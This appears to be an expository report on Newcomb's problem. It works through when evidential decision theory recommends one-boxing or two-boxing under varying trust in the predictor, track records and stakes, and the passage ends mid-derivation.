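# Distrust of the predictor, incomplete common knowledge and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem

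## Newcomb's problem and the evidential rule

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing.

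Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Most writers take EDT to recommend one-boxing, since one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is in the opaque box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best effects. CDT recommends two-boxing, since nothing the agent does now can change what the opaque box holds. EDT's recommendation depends on how much the agent trusts the predictor. An agent who thought the predictor no more accurate than a coin toss would have no evidential reason to leave $1,000 behind.

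### What Nozick stipulates

Nozick restated the problem in 1974, when Martin Gardner gave him the mathematical games column of *Scientific American* to answer readers' letters (*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*). The two versions contain several separate assumptions, and an agent could doubt one while accepting the rest.

The agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but Nozick puts no number on it. Later writers usually do. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, by Schmidtz and Wright, gives the predictor a history of being right 90 percent of the time and explains that this quantifies Nozick's phrase for use in calculations. However, an agent could accept that history without having the same degree of confidence in the predictor.

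The agent's confidence in the predictor rests on its record of correctly forecasting the agent's own choices in many other situations and many other people's choices in this one. In 1969 Nozick added that many of those people resemble the agent, and that the agent knows of no wrong prediction about himself. Craig (1987), who follows the 1969 text closely in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, reports that to strengthen the case for one-boxing, Nozick also says that everyone who one-boxed got the million, while the "shrewdies" who took both boxes got $1,000.

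By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has made the prediction and either filled the opaque box or left it empty. According to Craig, Nozick allowed that the money might go into the box after the choice, as long as this was based on the earlier prediction, and concluded that the crucial question is whether the act influences the state of the box. Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that even the prediction could come during or after the choice, provided the agent cannot affect it.

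The predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will let a random event, such as a coin toss, make the choice.

The 1974 text contains the sentence "You know these facts, he knows you know them and so on." The last three words make the facts what philosophers and game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Many later versions assume much less. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the agent knows all the features of his problem, but the entry does not specify what the predictor knows about the agent's knowledge.

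### Two arguments for two answers

The possible payoffs are these:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking only the opaque box compares the expected utility of each act, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen the agent's choice, so the agent will almost certainly get only $1,000 if he takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if he takes only the opaque box. Schmidtz and Wright calculate the expected utilities for a predictor who is right nine times in ten whichever act the agent chooses. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Nozick adds that an onlooker could sensibly bet at high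 odds that a two-boxer will get only $1,000, and that the two-boxer himself ought to offer the same bet if the payment came later.

The other argument relies on the dominance principle, which says that if one act turns out better than another whatever the state of the world, the agent should choose it. The million is either in the box or not, and in each column of the table two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Nozick supports this argument by imagining a third person who can see into the opaque box from the far side. Whatever that person sees, he will hope that the agent takes both boxes.

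The dominance disappears if the table's columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act does better in both columns. This suggests a compromise in which the agent relies on dominance only when the probabilities of the columns are the same whichever act the agent picks. In the original table they differ, so the compromise favours one-boxing. Many of Gardner's correspondents proposed it. Nozick had already formulated it in his first essay, but had rejected it because of cases like the following.

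A man knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene that kills its bearers in middle age and also inclines them to scholarship; T did not. The man would slightly prefer an academic career to professional baseball. In Craig's figures, the academic career is better by 5 units whoever the father was (−20 against −25 if it was S, 100 against 95 if it was T), while having T for a father is worth 120 units in either career. An evidential reasoner will therefore choose baseball if doing so raises his probability that T is his father by more than 5/120, or about 0.04. Nozick calls such reasoning "perfectly wild". What the man does now does not affect who his father was, even if it is evidence about it. Gardner prints Nozick's warning that a clear case like this one cannot settle a hard one unless somebody also explains why the hard one is less clear.

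### The evidential rule and the causal rule

Philosophers have since developed the two arguments into general theories. As Kment summarizes them in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, EDT evaluates an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, and CDT evaluates it by the agent's beliefs about the option's causal connections to those outcomes.

The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let the K's be the possible states of the world, let u be the agent's utility, and write P(K | A) for the probability of K given that he does A. EDT ranks each act A by

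V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A and K),

where Σ means adding up over all the states. In a form of CDT due to David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out beside several relatives, the ranking is instead by

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K),

where each K is now a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what he does. The act has dropped out of the probability. Other versions, from Robert Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, use the probability that a state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act. In Newcomb's problem they come to the same recommendation.

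Let S be the small sum of $1,000, L the large sum of $1,000,000, and p the agent's overall probability that the million is in the box. By the causal formula, one-boxing is worth pL and two-boxing is worth pL + S. The difference is S for any p, so information about the predictor's skill doesn't change what CDT recommends. Lewis, a two-boxer, says he would take the thousand no matter how reliable the predictive process was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel for the view that the case for two-boxing holds even if the predictor is certain to be right. Opponents of two-boxing reply that one-boxers end up richer, and causal theorists answer that the setup rewards irrationality. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute, because distrust of the predictor affects only the evidential side of it.

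### How large the evidence must be

EDT needs two probabilities where the causal formula needed one. Let a be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box given that he one-boxes, and b his probability that it is there given that he two-boxes. Take utility to be proportional to money for the moment. Then

- one-boxing is worth aL,
- two-boxing is worth b(L + S) + (1 − b)S, which simplifies to bL + S.

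One-boxing comes out ahead exactly when aL > bL + S, that is, when

**a − b > S/L.**

With Nozick's sums, the right-hand side is 0.001. The agent is indifferent if a − b equals 0.001, and EDT recommends two-boxing if a − b is smaller.

The condition depends only on the difference between a and b. If a = 0.01 and b = 0.005, the opaque box is very probably empty whatever the agent does, yet one-boxing has an expected value of $10,000 and two-boxing only $6,000. If a and b are both 0.9, the million is very probably there, but the agent's choice is no evidence about it, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in expectation.

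Matters are simpler when the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of agent. Write r for the reliability, the probability that the prediction is right given the act. Then a = r and b = 1 − r, the gap is 2r − 1, and the condition becomes

r > (1 + S/L)/2 = 0.5005.

Many of Gardner's readers did this calculation and reported that they would take only the second box if the predictor's chance of being right was at least .5005. Lewis reaches the same number without assuming that the predictor is equally reliable for both choices. He averages a, the agent's probability of a correct prediction given one-boxing, with 1 − b, the agent's probability of a correct prediction given two-boxing. That average exceeds (1 + S/L)/2 exactly when a − b exceeds S/L, the ratio Lewis calls r. He remarks that this is not a very high standard, and that a very imperfect replica of the agent could meet it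 as a predictor.

According to Lewis, when the standard is not met, the two conceptions of rationality no longer conflict, and the agent should take the thousand on either one. He says this can happen if the other party is too unlike the agent, if both are apt to choose at random, or if the small prize is too large a fraction of the big one.

### Stakes and the value of money

The last of those routes needs no distrust at all. If L stays at $1,000,000 and S grows, the required reliability climbs.

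| Small sum S | S/L | EDT recommends one-boxing when r is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| $500,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $900,000 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the evidential rule favors one-boxing in the first three rows but two-boxing in the fourth, where one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $1,000,000. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports Nozick's later observation that people change their choice when the $1,000 becomes $1 or $900,000. The evidential rule explains why a one-boxer would switch at $900,000 if his confidence in the predictor is below 0.95. It does not explain why a two-boxer would switch at $1, because EDT already recommends one-boxing at $1,000 if he trusts the predictor at all, and CDT still recommends two-boxing at $1.

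All these figures treat a dollar as worth the same to the agent however many he has. Nozick noticed that his correspondents were assuming this and said that the cutoff would otherwise be different, and *Two-boxing is irrational*, a defence of one-boxing, makes the same assumption explicit. Most people value an extra thousand less once they are rich. To allow for that, let w be the agent's wealth beforehand. EDT then recommends one-boxing when

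a·u(w + L) + (1 − a)·u(w) > b·u(w + L + S) + (1 − b)·u(w + S).

Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same. If the agent thinks the predictor equally reliable for both acts, the cutoff for one-boxing is about 0.526 with a starting wealth of $1,000, 0.505 with $10,000 and 0.501 with $100,000. The thousand matters more relative to the million than it would if utility were linear in money, but mainly when the opaque box is empty, because it adds almost nothing on top of a million.

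If an agent's utility function is unusual enough, EDT can recommend two-boxing even when he is almost certain that the predictor has foreseen his choice. Suppose he owes $1,000 to someone dangerous, due tonight, and cares only about paying it. The million is then worth no more to him than the thousand, so EDT recommends two-boxing, which guarantees the thousand, unless he is certain that the opaque box will be full if he one-boxes. William Riker, a political scientist who wrote to the column, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick replied that two people may make all the same choices among ordinary monetary gambles, which is how such values are measured, and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

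With the usual stakes and ordinary tastes, an agent who follows EDT can have little confidence in the predictor and still one-box. Because a and b are the agent's own probabilities, the predictor's actual skill, the honesty of the rules and what either party knows about the other's knowledge can change what EDT recommends only by changing a or b (or, in the case of the rules, the payoffs). Nozick's agent starts out very confident in the predictor, with a − b close to 1. For EDT to recommend two-boxing at the same stakes, the agent's doubts would have to push a − b below S/L.

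## What the predictor's track record shows

An agent usually has to work out a and b from what somebody tells him about the predictor's past, and often he hears only one figure or phrase. The predictor in Edmonds (2025), *Thought experiment 14*, is "almost always right", and the one in Slezak (2005), *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, is correct 95 percent of the time. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, supposes that the agent knows the predictor to be 51 percent accurate, and calculates that one-boxing is then worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. Borchert takes the probability of a correct prediction to be 0.51 both if the agent one-boxes and if he two-boxes. But "51 percent accurate" could also mean that 51 percent of all the predictions came true, which alone doesn't fix a or b.

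### The same accuracy with different values of a and b

Suppose 1,000 people have played, 900 of them one-boxed, and the predictor was right 900 times. Very different kinds of predictors could have this record.

| Predictor | Right about the 900 one-boxers | Right about the 100 two-boxers | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts one-boxing | 900 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Much better with one-boxers | 882 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
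| Equally good with both | 810 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Never misses a two-boxer | 800 | 100 | 0.889 | 0 | 0.889 |

All four predictors are right 90 percent of the time, but EDT doesn't recommend the same choice for all of them. The predictor in the first row fills every box, which requires no knowledge of the agents. An agent's choice is therefore no evidence about what his box holds, and EDT recommends two-boxing. The predictor in the second row is wrong about most two-boxers, but EDT still recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $980,000, against $821,000 for two-boxing.

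If q is the share of players who one-box, the overall accuracy A is

A = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b).

An agent who knows A and q still has one equation with two unknowns. He can put a floor under a − b, though. If the choice and the prediction were unrelated, the predictor could do no better than to name the more popular choice every time. When most players one-box, that earns an accuracy of q, and any accuracy beyond q must come from a difference between a and b. The exact bound is

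a − b ≥ (A − q)/(1 − q).

If 90 percent of players one-box, an accuracy above 90.01 percent guarantees that a − b exceeds 0.001, but an accuracy of 90 percent does not. If the players split evenly, a − b equals 2A − 1 regardless of how the predictor's mistakes are divided between one-boxers and two-boxers, so the cutoff for A is 0.5005, the figure Lewis found by averaging.

Polls give some idea of how evenly real players might split, and *Newcomb's Paradox* (Johnson 2025) collects several. In a *Guardian* poll with 31,854 votes, 53.5 percent chose one box and 46.5 percent chose both. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31.2 percent chose one box, 39.0 percent chose both, and the rest gave some other answer. If players split as the *Guardian*'s readers did, a predictor with 90 percent accuracy must have an a − b between 0.785 and 0.813. If they split as the philosophers who picked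 a side did, the range is 0.775 to 0.820. In populations like these, the overall accuracy is nearly as useful as separate figures for one-boxers and two-boxers.

However, people may choose differently when there is real money in the boxes than they do in a poll. The predictor's reputation could also change the split. If people hear that one-boxers become rich, more of them will one-box, and the agent will then be able to infer less about a − b from the predictor's overall accuracy.

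### Levi's objection

Isaac Levi argued early on that Newcomb's problem is underspecified. Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems* (first published in 1975), disputed Nozick's claim that the problem brings the maximization of expected utility into conflict with dominance. According to Borchert, Levi pointed out that Nozick calculates expected utility from the probabilities of the states given each act, but that one could also use their unconditional probabilities. Nozick's description doesn't supply the unconditional probabilities, so an agent who wants to maximize expected utility in this second sense doesn't have the numbers to do it.

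Borchert agrees, and borrows an example from Scott Sturgeon to show that a person can know a conditional probability without knowing the unconditional one. A box is full of colored balls, some with red spots. Exactly three are blue, and one of those has a red spot. If you draw a ball and it is blue, the probability that it has a red spot is 1/3, but you have no idea how probable it is that a ball drawn from the box will have one. In Borchert's view, a detailed record of 10,000 predictions would likewise justify precise values of a and b but no precise value of p, the overall probability that the million is in the opaque box. The agent could compute p from a and b if he knew how likely he was to one-box. Borchert thinks such probabilities are a poor basis for this decision, and Levi denied that someone who is still deliberating should assign probabilities to his own options at all.

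This version of the objection is a problem for CDT but not for EDT, because only CDT uses p. Borchert concludes that the causal formula by itself recommends nothing in Newcomb's problem. He suggests that causal theorists could reply by counting the dominance principle, or a generalization of it, as part of their theory. Either would be a small change, since two-boxing's $1,000 advantage doesn't depend on p.

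EDT has a similar problem only if the description leaves out a and b, for example by giving only the predictor's overall accuracy. If the description stipulates that a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the evidential calculation favors one-boxing while dominance favors two-boxing, which is the conflict Nozick described. So Levi's objection applies only to versions of the problem that omit these numbers. Maitzen and Wilson also refuse to pick either answer, but they argue that underdetermination prevents anyone from even setting up the problem, however reliable the predictor is.

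In *A note on newcombmania* (1982), Levi later described a case, quoted by Johnson, in which a and b have their usual values but CDT and EDT agree. A demon has drawn one opaque box from each of two urns. In the first urn, 10 of the 100 boxes contain a million dollars, and in the second, 90 of the 100 do. An agent who two-boxes gets $1,000 and the box from the first urn, while one who one-boxes gets the box from the second. Levi calls this "the pseudo Newcomb problem". One-boxing is worth $900,000 in expectation and two-boxing $101,000, as with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, but now CDT recommends one-boxing too, because the agent's choice determines which opaque box he gets. Someone who saw only a list of past choices and payouts couldn't tell the two setups apart. That doesn't matter for EDT, since a and b are the same in both.

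### When the 90 percent runs the other way

People often judge a weather forecaster by how often it rained when she said it would. If the agent's informant judged the predictor this way, the 90 percent figure is the probability of the choice given the prediction, whereas a and b depend on the probability of the prediction given the choice.

To get from one to the other, the agent needs a base rate. Let m be his probability, before he takes his own choice into account, that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Suppose that 90 percent of the people whom the predictor expected to one-box did so, and that 90 percent of those whom it expected to two-box did so. By Bayes' rule,

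a = 0.9m / (0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)),

b = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9(1 − m)).

If m is 0.5, a and b are the familiar 0.9 and 0.1. If m is 0.01, a is about 0.083 and b is about 0.001. The box is then probably empty whatever the agent does, but one-boxing is still worth about $83,000 on average, and two-boxing about $2,100.

EDT recommends two-boxing only when m is below about 0.0001 or above about 0.9999. At m = 0.0001, the predictor fills one box in ten thousand, so one-boxing is worth about $899 and two-boxing about $1,011. An agent might set m this low if he thought that the predictor hardly ever puts the million dollars in the box. Unless he has some special belief of that kind, he can mistake one conditional probability for the other and still get the right recommendation.

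Some people go further and conclude from the difference between the two probabilities that a record of this kind leaves the expected values undetermined. This is true of the exact values, but EDT gives the same recommendation for nearly every m. The probability of the prediction given the choice can also be high without the choice influencing the earlier prediction, which these people deny. In a place with good forecasters, most rainy days follow a forecast of rain the evening before, and the rain has no influence on that forecast.

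Johnson also quotes David Wolpert and Gregory Benford, who trace the whole dispute to what each side holds fixed. On their account, a one-boxer assumes that he controls how likely he is to make each choice but can't affect the probability of each prediction given each choice. A two-boxer assumes that the predictor can't affect the probability of each choice given the prediction. Suppose a two-boxer takes this to mean that he is equally likely to one-box whichever prediction the predictor made. Then his choice and the prediction are independent, a equals b, and EDT recommends two-boxing as well. But if that were true of every player, only luck could make the predictor more accurate than if it always predicted the more popular choice. A long record of greater accuracy is evidence that the assumption is false of most past players, and the agent would need a reason to think he is different.

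### Good records without a special predictor

A predictor can do well in a mixed population without any unusual insight. Suppose that the same people play every week, and that the predictor fills the box of anyone who one-boxed the week before. Half of the players one-box in any week, and each player repeats his last choice 95 percent of the time. The predictor will be right 95 percent of the time. For a player who has forgotten what he did last week, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, the same values as for a predictor who reads minds with 95 percent accuracy.

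A player who remembers last week and knows the predictor's rule already knows what is in his box. For him a and b are both 1 or both 0, so this week's payoff gives him no evidential reason to one-box. If the game will continue, however, one-boxing today costs him $1,000 and puts a million dollars in next week's box, so CDT recommends it too. Nozick's agent plays only once, so he doesn't have this reason to one-box.

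Under evidential decision theory, a mundane explanation for the predictor's success gives an agent grounds for two-boxing only if it implies that his own choice is not evidence about the prediction.

### Learning from a short record

The calculations so far treat past frequencies as probabilities, which is reasonable after many thousands of games. With fewer games, the agent's starting assumptions matter more.

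Suppose he begins with no idea how good the predictor is. He thinks its success rate with one-boxers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, thinks the same of its success rate with two-boxers, and treats the two rates as independent. Before he has seen any games, a and b are both 1/2 and EDT recommends two-boxing. If the predictor is then right about all n players he sees of one kind, his probability that it will be right about the next player of that kind is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. After one success with each kind of player, a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. One-boxing is now worth about $667,000 and two-boxing about $334,000, so after two games EDT recommends one-boxing.

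Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* gives the agent a longer record. The predictor has been right on all 100 observed occasions, and the players included both one-boxers and two-boxers. If there were 50 of each, a would be about 0.98 and b about 0.02. If only one of the 100 had two-boxed, a would be 0.99, but b would still be 1/3.

Johnson quotes the philosopher Andrew Irvine, who thinks the paradox goes away once we drop the false assumption that "past observed frequency is an infallible guide to probability". But the evidential argument doesn't depend on that assumption. After two games the observed frequency of success is 100 percent, but the agent's probability of another success is only 2/3, and EDT still recommends one-boxing.

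Irvine's warning has more force when the record is weak. Suppose the predictor was right about 51 of 100 one-boxers and 50 of 100 two-boxers. With the same uniform starting assumptions, a − b is about 0.0098, and EDT recommends one-boxing even though the record looks like guesswork. If the agent instead starts with even odds that the predictor was tossing a coin, he ends up about 98 percent sure that it was, because a coin-tosser is far more likely to produce this record than a predictor whose two success rates could be anything. His a − b then falls to about 0.00015, and EDT recommends two-boxing.

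More data would eventually settle the matter, but if the predictor was right about half of the time, an observer would need about two million players of each kind to distinguish an a − b of 0.001 from zero with ordinary statistical confidence. An agent who follows EDT has to act before then, using the probabilities he has.

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals*, Hoang (2020) considers a player who believes that the predictor applies Bayes' rule to everything the player knows and possibly to additional data. Hoang proves that whether one-boxing is the better strategy depends on the player's prior about the additional data. If the predictor has no additional data, a player who could do the predictor's calculation could work out the prediction himself, so his choice would tell him nothing new about it.

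### A record of one-boxers only

Suppose the agent has seen 100 people one-box and all of them win the million, but has never seen anyone two-box. If he treats the predictor's two success rates as unrelated, then a is about 0.99 and b stays at 1/2 however many one-boxers win. But this ignores the obvious possibility that nobody is predicting anything and whoever runs the game fills every box.

Let the agent start with even odds between a predictor whose reliability is 0.99 for both acts and someone who always fills the box. The predictor would get 100 one-boxers in a row right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.37. The person who fills every box would produce the same record with certainty. The agent's credence that he is facing a predictor therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.37/1.37, or about 0.27. (This assumes that his own choice is no evidence about which of the two he is facing.)

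His a is now about 0.997 and his b about 0.735. EDT still recommends one-boxing, which has an expected value of about $997,000, against $736,000 for two-boxing. He thinks it nearly three times as likely that there is no predictor as that there is one, but the chance that there is one is worth far more to him than the extra $1,000 from two-boxing. The same calculation works with any number of rival hypotheses.

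Each further winner makes the agent less confident that there is a predictor, because a predictor of reliability 0.99 would sometimes make a mistake. After 686 winners in a row, a − b drops below 0.001 and EDT recommends two-boxing. This result depends on the figure of 0.99. If the alternative to someone who fills every box is a perfect predictor, both hypotheses fit every observation equally well, so the agent's credence in the predictor and a − b both stay at 0.5, no matter how many one-boxers he sees win.

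The agent would learn more from seeing one two-boxer than from seeing hundreds more one-boxers. If the two-boxer finds the opaque box empty, nobody is filling every box. Somebody might still be filling 99 percent of them at random, but the empty box is 99 times as probable if the agent is facing the predictor than if the boxes are filled that way. This is why Nozick's remark that the "shrewdies" who took both boxes got only $1,000 is an important part of his story.

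### Selected and staged records

How much an agent can learn from a track record also depends on how the games in it were selected. Suppose the organizer shows the agent 100 correct predictions but would have thrown away any incorrect ones. Someone who predicts by tossing a coin can collect 100 correct predictions in about 200 games. If the organizer would have had 100 successes to show however accurate the predictor was, seeing them shouldn't change the agent's opinion of the predictor. An agent who began with a = b would still have a = b, and EDT would still recommend two-boxing.

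Other kinds of selection weaken the evidence less. Suppose a newspaper interviews only players who became millionaires. If half of all players two-box and every box is filled, about half of the people interviewed should be two-boxers. A hundred interviews without a two-boxer would then be strong evidence that two-boxers seldom find the million, provided the newspaper wasn't leaving them out for some other reason. Like the record in the last example, this one contains only winning one-boxers, but here the agent knows that two-boxers who found the million would have appeared in it.

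The predictor might also choose its players. If it invites only people it finds easy to predict, its record will be better than it could manage with the general public. This gives an agent reason for distrust if he persuaded someone to let him play, but not if he was invited in the same way as the others, since he is then probably easy to predict too.

In a staged record, the past players are accomplices who agreed beforehand what they would choose. The predictor was right about all of them but may be unable to foresee what a stranger will do. Evidential decision theory can still recommend one-boxing to an agent who suspects staging. It does so when a − b, the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing, is above 0.001. If a staged record would make the agent's choice no evidence about his box, a 50 percent suspicion of staging halves a − b, which leaves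 it well above 0.001 if it was large before.

### Whether the past players resemble the agent

Even an honest and complete record only shows how well the predictor did with other people. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) has the agent know that many of the past players are "similar to you", but does not specify which kind of similarity matters.

Suppose that 500 physicists and 500 economists have played, and that 450 of the physicists and 50 of the economists one-boxed. The predictor forecast one-boxing for every physicist and two-boxing for every economist, so it was right 900 times out of 1,000. The million went to 450 of the 500 one-boxers and 50 of the 500 two-boxers. On these totals a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and EDT strongly recommends one-boxing.

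A physicist who sees the same record broken down by profession learns that every physicist found the million, including the 50 who two-boxed. If she judges by the other physicists, a and b are both 1. They are both 0 for an economist who judges by the other economists. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing to each of them, though it would have recommended one-boxing if they had seen only the totals.

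Philosophers call the choice of which group to use the reference class problem. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group for which there is good evidence, but narrower groups usually provide less evidence. Someone who compares himself only with left-handed physicists of his own age who have read Nozick may find three past players, and nobody exactly like him has played before. Writing about Newcomb's problem in 1980, Henry Kyburg distinguished stochastic from epistemic independence. Two things can be correlated in a population, and so not stochastically independent, while one is no evidence of the other for a person who knows enough about his own case. The physicist is in this position, but an agent who only has a general feeling that he is unlike other people is not, because he has no figures showing that a and b are equal for people like him.

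The predictor's successes with the agent's own past choices are evidence about him rather than about other people, but they may not carry over to Newcomb's problem. A friend who can always guess what the agent will order for dinner might be bad at guessing how many boxes he will take. If the agent has never played before, he has no past one-boxing or two-boxing from which to estimate a and b directly. The predictor's successes with his other choices can still make him more confident that its success with other players will carry over to him.

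## How much distrust of the predictor it takes

An agent who distrusts the predictor may suspect that the whole thing is a hoax and nobody is predicting anything, not just that the predictor makes a few extra mistakes. He then can't get a and b from the predictor's reported success rate. He can still calculate them under each explanation he takes seriously and average the results, weighting each explanation by his credence (degree of belief) in it.

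### Real predictors and rigged boxes

Let c be the agent's credence that he faces a real predictor of reliability r. Suppose he thinks that otherwise the opaque box is always empty or always full. With a real predictor, the probability of the million is higher by 2r − 1 if he one-boxes than if he two-boxes. With a rigged box, it is the same whichever he does. So, as long as his choice is no evidence about which kind of game he is in,

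a − b = c(2r − 1).

Suppose r is 0.99 but c is only 0.05, so that the agent is 95 percent sure the box is rigged.

| If there is no predictor, the box is | a | b | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always empty | 0.0495 | 0.0005 | $49,500 | $1,500 |
| always full | 0.9995 | 0.9505 | $999,500 | $951,500 |

One-boxing is $48,000 ahead in both rows. The agent's opinion about what a rigged box contains changes a and b a great deal, but by the same amount.

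With Nozick's sums and r = 0.99, EDT recommends two-boxing only if 0.98c is below 0.001, so c must be below about 0.00102. The agent has to be about 99.9 percent sure that there is no real predictor. If he thinks that even a real predictor would be right only 60 percent of the time, the cutoff rises to 0.005. Raising the small sum raises the cutoff much more.

| S/L | EDT recommends two-boxing when c is below (r = 0.99) |
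|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00102 |
| 0.1 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.510 |
| 0.9 | 0.918 |

If the transparent box held $500,000, an agent who thought a real predictor slightly less likely than not would two-box.

Doubt of this kind shrinks a − b but can't make it negative, because none of these hypotheses makes the million more probable for two-boxers than for one-boxers.

Few people are doubtful enough for that, but the economist John Quiggin may be. Writing as John Q (2016), in *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, he puts the odds against the existence of such a being at a million to one. At that credence, the evidence from one-boxing is worth 98 cents. He mentions that people may overweight small chances of extreme outcomes, but thinks this doesn't matter at such long odds. They would have to overweight the chance about a thousandfold for it to matter.

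Quiggin's figure is for whether the being exists, before anyone has offered him boxes. Seeing it at work should change his mind quickly. If the only alternative is someone who guesses by tossing a coin, eleven correct predictions in a row are about 1,800 times as probable with a predictor of reliability 0.99. That is enough to raise a credence of one in a million above the cutoff. The same record wouldn't favor a predictor over a hoaxer who could stage it. Quiggin says that if the being did appear, he would admit that he had bet wrong and take both boxes anyway. By then he would no longer doubt that the being exists, so distrust can't be his reason for taking both.

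All of this assumes that utility is linear in money, which matters more here than it did for reliability. Suppose that the agent's utility is the logarithm of his wealth and that he thinks the opaque box is empty if there is no real predictor. The cutoff for c is then about 0.004 if he starts with $100,000, 0.021 if he starts with $10,000 and 0.102 if he starts with $1,000. One reader who replied to John Q wrote that he could afford to bet the $1,000 but would take both boxes in an instant if he were broke. For someone in that position, being 90 percent sure of a hoax is enough to justify taking both boxes. This holds only if he expects a hoaxer to leave the box empty. If he expects it to be full, the extra thousand adds little to his utility, and the cutoff is lower than with linear utility.

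### A predictor who rewards two-boxers

The agent's doubts can do more if he thinks that the predictor might be perverse, putting the million in the box for people it expects to two-box. Let d be his credence in such a predictor and s its reliability. Then

a − b = c(2r − 1) − d(2s − 1).

John Q also has this possibility in mind. He compares the problem to Pascal's wager and thinks that any being who offered him the boxes would be just as likely to believe that greed is good. In that case c equals d. If the two possible predictors are also equally reliable, a − b is zero and EDT recommends two-boxing, whatever the value of c.

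EDT can recommend two-boxing even when c is slightly greater than d. If r and s are both 0.99, it does so whenever c − d is below 0.00102. An agent with c = 0.01 would need d to be above about 0.009, so a small credence in a perverse predictor can be enough for someone who already thinks a real predictor unlikely. If c is above about 0.5005, EDT can't recommend two-boxing, because the credence left for the perverse predictor is too small.

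Even a very short track record makes c and d unequal. Suppose the agent starts with c = d = 0.01 and is otherwise sure that the box is always empty. He then watches one person take both boxes and find no million. This is 99 times as probable with the ordinary predictor as with the perverse one, so d falls to about 0.0001 while c stays at about 0.01. His a − b rises to about 0.0097, and EDT recommends one-boxing. Quiggin's symmetry is therefore more plausible for a predictor with no track record than for one with the record Nozick describes.

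An agent with no record to go on would still need a reason to take the perverse hypothesis as seriously as the ordinary one, when the organizer has told him the opposite. One reader of John Q's post suspected the being of spite and of playing mind games. But a spiteful organizer could just leave every box empty, which is the plain kind of doubt, while a perverse predictor has to pay a million dollars to people who ignored its advice. A mistake might explain that better than malice. If the staff who fill the boxes had swapped the labels on the predictor's forecasts, a good predictor would reliably reward two-boxers until somebody noticed.

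The agent could also accept that the predictor is honest and usually right but think it would be wrong about him. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that this is easier to believe when the predictor is 90 percent accurate than when it is 99.99 percent accurate. At 90 percent, the agent might think he has a characteristic, shared by less than a tenth of the population, that makes the predictor's success with other people irrelevant to him. But that would only make his choice uninformative about the prediction. If he is 99 percent sure that he is special in this way, a − b is still 0.008, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

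An agent who distrusts the predictor has a better case for two-boxing if he thinks it is systematically wrong about people like him. Suppose it always misreads the same tenth of the population and is right about everyone else. EDT recommends two-boxing if he is at least about 50 percent sure that he belongs to the misread tenth. If he starts at 10 percent, he needs evidence that is about nine times as probable if he belongs to that group as if he doesn't. If the predictor misreads only one person in 10,000, the evidence has to be nearly 10,000 times as probable. A feeling of being hard to read is unlikely to be such strong evidence, since many people the predictor gets right presumably have it too.

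### When the choice is evidence about the game

The formulas above assume that the agent's choice is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. If it is evidence, a small correlation between choice and hypothesis can outweigh a small credence in the predictor.

Suppose c is 0.01 and r is 0.99. The agent thinks the probability of an always-full box is 0.10 if he one-boxes and 0.11 if he two-boxes, and he assigns the remaining probability to an always-empty box. Then a is 0.1099 and b is 0.1101, so a − b is −0.0002. Two-boxing is worth $111,100 and one-boxing $109,900. If the probability of an always-full box had been the same for both choices, one-boxing would have been worth $8,800 more than two-boxing.

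In general, if f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities of an always-full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing, and c is the same for both,

a − b = c(2r − 1) − (f₂ − f₁).

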